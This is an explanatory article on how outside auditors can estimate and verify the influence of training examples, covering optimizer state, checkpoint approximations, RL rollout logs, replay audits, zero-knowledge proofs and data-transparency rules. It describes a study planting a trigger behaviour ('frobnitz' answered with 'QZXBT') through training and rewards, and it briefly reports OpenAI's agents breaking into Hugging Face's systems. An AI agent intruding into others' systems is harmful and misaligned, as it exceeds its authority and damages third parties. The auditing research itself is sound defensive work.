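Lost optimizer state can also leave the influence undetermined. Suppose that for some parameter, AdamW's average gradient and the square root of its average squared gradient are both 0.1. AdamW divides the first by the second and gets 1. It would also get 1 if both numbers were 1, so the saved weights before and after the update would be the same in either case. But the update is ten times as sensitive to a small change in the average gradient when both numbers are 0.1.

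Both averages start at zero, so the auditor can always recover them by replaying the run from the beginning, if the rest of the record is complete. Restarting from a later checkpoint with the averages set to zero takes less compute but doesn't reproduce the run, because the wrong averages push the weights off their original path while the error fades. At OPEN-1B's setting for squared gradients, 0.95, only 0.6% of the old average remains after 100 steps. At 0.999, which Deng and colleagues used for Llama, 37% remains after 1,000 steps.

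### Estimates from Pythia's public checkpoints

When replaying the steps between checkpoints would take too much compute, researchers can approximate them. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, August 2026) does this for the Pythia models. Each Pythia run has 154 public checkpoints, at step 0, at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000.

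Their score measures how far an example moved the model toward its final weights. Let $u_k$ be example $k$'s part of the update at step $t$, which they take to be $-\eta_t$ times its gradient. The exact score is

$$2\,u_k^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t)-u_k^\top(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)$$

Added up over a batch, these scores equal the reduction in squared distance to the final weights, provided that the run used plain SGD.

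For a step between checkpoints $c$ and $c'$, they freeze two quantities. They compute the gradient and the remaining distance at $\theta_c$, the earlier checkpoint, and they replace the single update $\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t$ with the whole change $\theta_{c'}-\theta_c$. It seems drastic to put the sum of up to 1,000 updates in place of one, but rearranging both formulas shows why it is reasonable:

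$$2\,u_k^\top\Big[\theta_T-\tfrac12(\theta_t+\theta_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{becomes}\quad 2\,\tilde u_k^\top\Big[\theta_T-\tfrac12(\theta_c+\theta_{c'})\Big]$$

Here $\tilde u_k$ uses the gradient at $\theta_c$. The approximation measures the distance from the midpoint between two checkpoints to the final weights, instead of from the midpoint of one step.

To test the approximation, Nishida and colleagues retrained three 1,000-step intervals of the smallest model, Pythia-70M, and saved every state. They compared exact and approximate scores for 100 examples from each step:

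| Interval | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Steps 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.592 |
| Steps 10,000 to 11,000 | 0.811 |
| Steps 100,000 to 101,000 | 0.947 |

Agreement improved because the weights changed less between later checkpoints. The test measures only the error from freezing, because the "exact" scores also assume plain SGD and ignore Adam's running averages. It also covers only one model, and the largest model in the study is about 170 times larger, with 12 billion parameters.

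The score also doesn't measure the effect of leaving an example out. A page could move the model toward its final weights without affecting the dose the model gives. When Nishida and colleagues instead used a TracIn-style score for specific subjects, the results depended heavily on the subject and did not consistently reproduce their main finding, a shift from literature early in training to science and technology later.

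Freezing could cause much larger errors in an estimate of leave-one-out influence, because an error in the Hessian would compound over as many as 1,000 steps between checkpoints. The correlations in the table therefore don't carry over to SGD-influence or AdamW-influence.

### Missing rollouts in online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data. It produces answers, called rollouts, which a reward function scores, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. An auditor may be able to find a lost web page in an archive, but nobody else has a copy of a lost rollout. Regenerating it requires the weights, prompt and random state from that moment, and even then a tiny rounding difference can change one token and every token after it.

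In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten examples and then from bonus rewards for some early rollouts that contained the answer. The cause was known from a closely matched earlier experiment, in which retraining without the rewarded rollouts made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less frequent, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

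The training logs held only hashes of the rollouts, which are short fingerprints that can confirm a copy is genuine but can't be used to recreate the text. Nautiyal therefore generated new rollouts from saved checkpoints and compared their gradients with a gradient representing the behaviour. The measure was how often a rollout with "QZXBT" scored above one without it, after correcting for how fluent the text was, where 0.5 is chance.

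| Training run | First set of rollouts | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 0 | 0.486 | 0.446 |
| Seed 1 | 0.624 | 0.526 |
| Seed 2 | 0.629 | not generated |

For seed 1, the same weights produced both sets of rollouts, yet the first set appears to show that the method works and the second is consistent with chance. New rollouts are therefore a poor replacement for the originals. Keeping the original text would remove this source of variation but would not make the method accurate.

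A log can also combine information that nobody can separate later. Nautiyal first saved one gradient per training step, shared by all the rollouts in that step. Attribution then picked the right rollouts four to five times as often as chance, but ranking by gradient size alone did about as well. Among the steps that had changed the model, every method was close to chance. An earlier version of the software saved only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which left out everything specific to the token "QZXBT".

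The developer also needs to keep the rewards of the other answers in the same group. The training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's weight in the update by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers earn 8, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 2 and the sample standard deviation is 4, so the weights are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first answer had never existed, the other three would have had equal rewards and weights of zero. Deleting only the first answer's term from the update is a different change, because it leaves the other three weights at −0.5.

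Removing a rollout would have changed the model slightly, and the model might then have written different answers in later rollouts. The auditor can hold the later rollouts fixed, which requires their text, or let the altered model generate new ones, which requires the prompts, reward function and random state. With a fixed random state, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves an answer exactly the same but occasionally changes it completely, and a derivative cannot predict these jumps.

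Even detailed logs of reinforcement learning may lack information needed to replay the training. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a ledger that records every interaction with the environment and a hash of the weights before and after every update. The paper states that the ledger does not certify the optimizer state or the random-number state.

### What open models release

Donaghy and colleagues sort models by how much their developers disclose. The table adds details from Nishida and colleagues for Pythia:

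| Models | What outsiders can get | Main obstacle to an exact replay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini, Grok | Answers through an interface | No weights or training records |
| Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM | Final weights, with varying detail about data and methods | Incomplete data and training records |
| OLMo, Apertus, Marin | Weights, training data and recipe | Rounding differs between machines |
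| Pythia | 154 checkpoints per run, training data and the order of its use | Rounding differs between machines |
| OPEN-1B | Checkpoints every 100 steps, training data and its order, optimizer settings, seed and code | None, according to Gensyn |

A checkpoint may contain only the model's weights, which are enough for many uses, but resuming an AdamW run also requires the optimizer's running averages. OPEN-1B's checkpoints include these at full 32-bit precision. Before planning a replay of Pythia, OLMo or any other open model, an auditor should check that the files include the running averages and that the data order is specific enough to rebuild each batch.

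X's exact replays cover new training that X recorded from the start, so they don't show that the original Pythia runs can be replayed. X notes that the same guarantee is generally impossible for a model whose developer did not keep the necessary records.

OPEN-1B comes closest to a complete record, though the evidence so far comes from Gensyn, its developer. The run stopped and restarted several times, and Gensyn's engineers compared hashes wherever a new segment repeated steps from an old one. Gensyn says anyone can reproduce a step bit for bit on Nvidia GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors. The model is also small and fairly weak, averaging 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo 2 1B, trained on ten times as much text, averaged 31.9.

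Even with this record, influence is hard to estimate with derivatives. OPEN-1B rounds its stored weights to about two or three significant digits after every update. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. Leaving out one of 1,152 sequences might shift an update by 0.0000004, so roughly one such weight in 300 would jump to the next value and the rest would not change. The run also rounds most weights to 8 bits when it computes the loss, and its gradients ignore that rounding. An influence formula would have to treat these jumps as smooth changes, whereas a replay without the sequence would reproduce them exactly.

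## How an outside auditor can check an influence claim

Suppose the developer tells the auditor that removing the medical web page would lower the wrong dose's margin by 0.02. The developer supplied the training record and the calculation, so the auditor has to establish that the record is authentic, that the developer computed the score correctly from it, and that the score is close to the true influence. Checking the record and the arithmetic doesn't establish that the score is accurate, because even an exact metagradient can mispredict the effect of removing an example.

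An auditor can't take the scores on trust, because a party with a stake in them can shift them while leaving the model's accuracy almost unchanged. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) showed this for influence functions, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) showed it for training shared between several institutions.

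### Is the training record authentic?

Replaying the whole run would expose any false step, but it takes about as much computation as the training did. *ReplayAudit* describes a way to replay only part of a run, for a client who pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider has to fix the record before anyone chooses which parts to check:

1. During training, the provider computes a hash of each step's record. Each hash also covers the previous one, which fixes the order of the steps.
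2. After the last step, the provider hands over a seal containing the last hash in the chain and a hash of the final weights. Any later change to a step would no longer match the seal.
3. Only then does the auditor choose steps at random. A provider who knew the choice in advance could train honestly on those steps alone.
4. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, reruns training up to that step, and compares the weights, the loss and the size of the update with the record.

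If a fraction $f$ of the steps is false and the auditor makes $s$ independent checks of one step each, the probability of finding at least one false step is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^s$$

If 1% of the steps are false, checking 300 randomly chosen steps will find at least one false step with probability $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, however long the run was. But if a run of 10,000 steps contains only one false step, 300 checks will find it about 3% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the auditor would have to check 9,500 different steps.

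Random checks of training steps are good at catching a developer who falsifies many of them, but hiding one web page is much harder to detect. Suppose the run used the page once, and the developer replaced it with a harmless page in the record of that batch. Every later step would still replay correctly from the recorded weights, so only one step in the record would be false. If the developer admits using the page and says when, the auditor can check that step directly.

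The computation a check requires depends on how often the provider saved a checkpoint. If the provider saved one before every step, an auditor replays 300 steps to make 300 checks. If the provider saved one every 100 steps, each check requires replaying an average of about 50 steps, or 15,000 steps for 300 checks. For a run of 10,000 steps, replaying the whole run once would take less work and miss nothing. Frequent checkpoints are more practical with LoRA, the fine-tuning method in these tests, because it trains only a small set of added weights.

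*ReplayAudit* requires the replayed weights to match the recorded ones bit for bit. If the auditor accepted small deviations, a provider could keep each step within the limit and let the deviations add up. An exact match requires the same type of GPU and the same software. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the whole system made training 13 to 50% slower, with the largest slowdown for the longest text sequences. Nearly all of the slowdown came from forcing the GPU to give repeatable results, and hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

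The main detection test used a 100-step run of Qwen2.5-7B with a checkpoint every five steps and three planted violations: a false loss, a false update size and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps, eight from the 15 with the most unusual recorded values and two from the rest. The first seven passed. The eighth failed because the recorded update size was zero, while the replayed one was 0.085. The audit stopped there, after 145 seconds, whereas training took 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at the other two violations also caught them. These results show that the system works from end to end, but a recorded update size of zero is conspicuous, and a careful cheat would have entered a plausible number.

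A second test measured whether it saves time to concentrate on unusual steps. It used a smaller model, also trained for 100 steps. The table gives the number of checks needed for at least a 90% chance of picking a false step:

| Violation | Uniform checks | Checks guided by unusual values | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
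| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Guided checks took longer for the skipped updates because none of them ranked among the most unusual steps. The experimenters also used their knowledge of the false steps to calculate how many checks were needed, which a real auditor couldn't do. The run was also only 100 steps long. With checkpoints every five steps, a check replays three steps on average, so 37 uniform checks replay about 111 steps, more than a full replay. The potential savings over a full replay are much larger in long runs.

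A successful audit shows that the checked steps agree with the sealed record. It doesn't show that the training data was sound, so a provider who openly trained on poisoned examples would pass. The tested version also doesn't prove that the batches came from the client's own dataset. The auditor also has to connect the record to the deployed model. An auditor who receives the deployed weights can compare their hash with the seal, but one who can only query the model can't tell which weights produced the answers.

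### Did the developer compute the score correctly?

An auditor with the full record can rerun the influence formula. However, developers may refuse to hand over the data to protect privacy or trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer show that a calculation on the data was correct without revealing the data.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the data, which keeps the data hidden and prevents the developer from changing it later. The developer then expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials that hold only if every step was right. The auditor tests these equations at random points, which is reliable because two different polynomials of degree $d$ can agree at no more than $d$ points. If there are $10^{19}$ possible points and the degree is 1,000, a false equation passes a random test with a probability of at most one in $10^{16}$. In practice, the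 developer usually derives the points from a hash of the proof so far and can therefore produce a single file that anyone can check later.

*ZK-VALUE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this to data markets, where an operator divides a buyer's payment among the suppliers of training data. The division is usually based on the Shapley value, which is the gain in performance from adding an example to a group of other examples, averaged over all possible groups. Computing it exactly would require training a new model for every group, so the system replaces the trained model with a simple rule. It sorts the examples into buckets so that similar examples tend to land together. A group's performance on a test example is then the share of its members in the test example's bucket that have the correct label.

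This rule makes the Shapley value a short formula. For a bucket with $M \ge 2$ training examples, $M^+$ of them correctly labelled, let $H_M = 1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac1M$. Each example in the bucket receives

$$\frac{H_M}{M}-\frac{(M^+-1)(H_M-1)}{M(M-1)} \ \text{ if its label is correct}, \qquad -\frac{M^+(H_M-1)}{M(M-1)} \ \text{ if not}$$

If two of three examples are correct, each correct one gets 0.472 and the wrong one gets $-0.278$. The scores add up to 0.667, the share of correct labels. The final score averages these values over many test examples and several random ways of forming the buckets.

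The formula uses only counts, so proving that it was calculated correctly takes little computation. But it doesn't use gradients or a training run, so the scores would be the same whichever model the buyer trained. A valid proof therefore shows that the operator divided the payment by the agreed rule, but not whether the medical web page changed a deployed model's answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 12 datasets. Generating a proof took between 6 and 135 seconds for the ten datasets of up to 10,000 examples. For the two image datasets, it took 38 minutes with 50,000 examples and 24 minutes with 60,000. Checking a proof always took less than five seconds, although the files ranged from 356 MB to more than 1 GB. The scores found wrong labels almost as well as those from a standard nearest-neighbour method, with a difference of at most 0.033 in the area under the ROC curve (where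 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Wang and colleagues state the same limit for finding examples with noisy features, but their results show a drop of up to 0.076.

Proofs for scores based on gradients are at a much earlier stage. According to Wang and colleagues, the largest published test of ZK-DV, a system for one such score, covered 256 examples and took about 50 minutes per data seller. They also tried SP1, a general tool that can in principle prove any program, but it failed to prove even their bucket formula on the smallest dataset after running for an hour and using 87 GB of memory. A proof of SGD-influence for a language model would have to cover the example's gradient and a Hessian product at every later training step, which is a far larger calculation than any of these.

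### Are the scores close to the best possible?

Even a complete proof that the calculation was done correctly would not show that the formula is accurate. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) addresses accuracy directly. In its protocol, a prover with a lot of computing power, such as the developer, exchanges messages with a verifier that has little, such as the auditor. The auditor then accepts or rejects the developer's scores.

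The scores have to predict the model's output when the developer trains on a random subset of the data. Let $x_i$ be 1 if example $i$ is in the subset and $-1$ if it isn't, and let $f(x)$ be the output of the model trained on that subset with a fixed random seed. The scores $a_i$ predict $f(x)$ as $\sum_i a_i x_i$. Removing example $i$ changes $x_i$ from 1 to $-1$, so its predicted influence is $-2a_i$.

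The auditor could draw some random subsets, train a model on each, and measure the mean squared error of the predictions. With a number of retrainings proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, the measured error would be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with high probability, however large the dataset. But a low error doesn't show that the scores are right, because the auditor doesn't know how low the error could have been. Suppose there are two training examples, A and B, and the output is

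$$f(x) = 0.3\,x_A + 0.1\,x_B + 0.2\,x_A x_B$$

If each example is present half the time, the best scores are 0.3 and 0.1. Their error is $0.2^2=0.04$, because no set of scores can predict the $x_Ax_B$ term. If the developer pays suppliers in proportion to their scores and halves both scores to save money, the error rises only to 0.065. The auditor cannot tell that this is too high, because it would be the lowest achievable error if the output were $0.15x_A+0.05x_B+0.255x_Ax_B$.

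The auditor therefore also needs to know the lowest possible error, preferably without finding the best scores. A method that Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues published in 2022 estimates it from pairs of similar subsets. Draw one subset at random, then form a second by copying each example's status with probability $\rho$ and drawing it afresh otherwise. In the example, the average product of the two outputs is $0.1\rho+0.04\rho^2$. At $\rho=1$, the subsets are identical and the average is 0.14. Measurements at small values of $\rho$ reveal the slope, 0.1, which is the part that scores can explain. The remaining 0.04 is the lowest possible error. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ retrainings, which Karchmer and colleagues shift mostly to the developer:

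1. The auditor chooses on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ random subsets, each with a random seed, and secretly marks about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of them for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on every subset and sends back the models, together with the scores.
3. The auditor retrains the marked models and stops if any of them doesn't match.
4. From the developer's models, the auditor estimates both the error of the scores and the lowest possible error. If the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the auditor rejects the scores.

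A developer who falsified many of the models would probably fail the spot checks, for the same reason that the sampling formula works for training steps. Karchmer and colleagues prove that a few false models can't distort the estimate of the lowest error enough to matter.

If both sides follow the protocol, the auditor ends up with scores whose error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible, with probability at least $1-\delta$ (completeness). If the developer cheats in any way, even with unlimited computing power, the auditor accepts scores with a larger error than this with probability at most $\delta$ (soundness). The auditor has to retrain the model on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ times, a number that doesn't grow with the dataset and grows only logarithmically with the number of queries.

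So the guarantee reduces the auditor's retraining but doesn't avoid it, and it becomes very expensive for a claim about one document. When the subsets contain half the data on average, the error above the minimum equals the sum of the squared errors in the individual scores. All of it could be in the score of the medical web page, whose predicted influence could then be wrong by as much as $2\sqrt\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants and the factor for $\delta$:

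| $\varepsilon$ | Auditor's retrainings | Developer's retrainings | Possible error in one example's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 million | 0.2 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 0.02 |

The developer also has to compute the scores. Karchmer and colleagues note that one well-known set of retraining-based scores for CIFAR-10 required training three million networks. A developer who used a gradient method that needs less computation might follow every instruction and still fail, because the scores could be too far from the best ones.

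The best possible scores can also be poor estimates of leave-one-out influence. In the example, removing A while B is present changes the output from 0.6 to $-0.4$, a change of $-1.0$. The best score for A predicts a change of $-0.6$, the average effect of removing A when B may or may not be present. The auditor could get closer to the full dataset by using subsets that contain 99% of the examples. But then the web page would be missing from only 1% of the subsets, so a mistake in its score would count for only about a twenty-fifth as much in the measured error.

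If an auditor wants to check the influence of one page and has a complete training record, replaying the training once without that page takes less computation than the protocol and gives an exact answer. The protocol is more useful when the auditor has thousands of scores to check and cares most about their overall quality, as when the scores are used to set payments to data suppliers.

### What rules and audits ask for

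The best-known transparency rules for training data concern its contents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. The template covers the main data sources, including a list of the largest web domains the provider crawled. California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material.

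Neither rule requires influence estimates, or the checkpoints and data order needed to compute them. A summary might show that the developer crawled the site that listed the wrong dose, but not whether training used that page, let alone whether the page changed the model's answer.

Some laws also call for audits or incident reports. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point to recent audit and assessment rules in New York City, California and the EU. They also note that some duties are narrow. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A chatbot giving a wrong dose might fall under such a law if it caused serious harm, but the duty to report the incident wouldn't require the developer to trace it to the training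 data.

Auditors also depend on what the developer lets them see. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, the investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Checking an influence claim would take far more access and computing time than this investigation had. In six days, a single GPU could replay fewer than four of the roughly 810 segments between OPEN-1B's checkpoints.

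Goyal and colleagues also measured how far extra data and computing power can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could make, and how much of the target model they could see. More queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access when the auditor had to estimate a classifier's bias between two groups. Deeper access helped more when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the classifier's answer to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final predictions did no better than chance on this second task, however many queries it made, but access to the classifier's internal layers improved its accuracy.

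Influence probably resembles the second case, though it was not one of their tasks. Training runs with different histories can produce the same model even if the same page had a different influence in each. An auditor without the training record therefore can't tell those runs apart, however many times they query the finished model.

Some attribution tools now produce reports meant for regulators. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes software that saves a compressed gradient for each example during training, along with the file and row it came from. The software can export a report with a hash of the model, the source rows, and the average and highest influence scores. The report is labeled with Article 26 of the AI Act, which Nautiyal expects to take effect in December 2027. That article requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to keep automatically generated logs, but keeping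 these logs does not require estimating influence. The report's main fields do not include an error bound for the scores.

Saving the gradients takes fairly little extra time. It added 2.6% to the fine-tuning time for Pythia-1B and 11.3% for Pythia-6.9B, compared with 10.7% and 27.0% for LogIX, an existing tool. There is much less evidence that the scores are accurate at this scale. On a small transformer trained from scratch, the LDS was 0.64, the same as for LogIX within the margin of error. On Pythia-160M, the best LDS of any method was about 0.07, too low to tell the methods apart. Nautiyal did not measure accuracy on the two larger models, because it would have taken hundreds of retrainings. A company could therefore add these scores to a compliance file with little extra computation, even if no one has tested whether they are accurate for its model.
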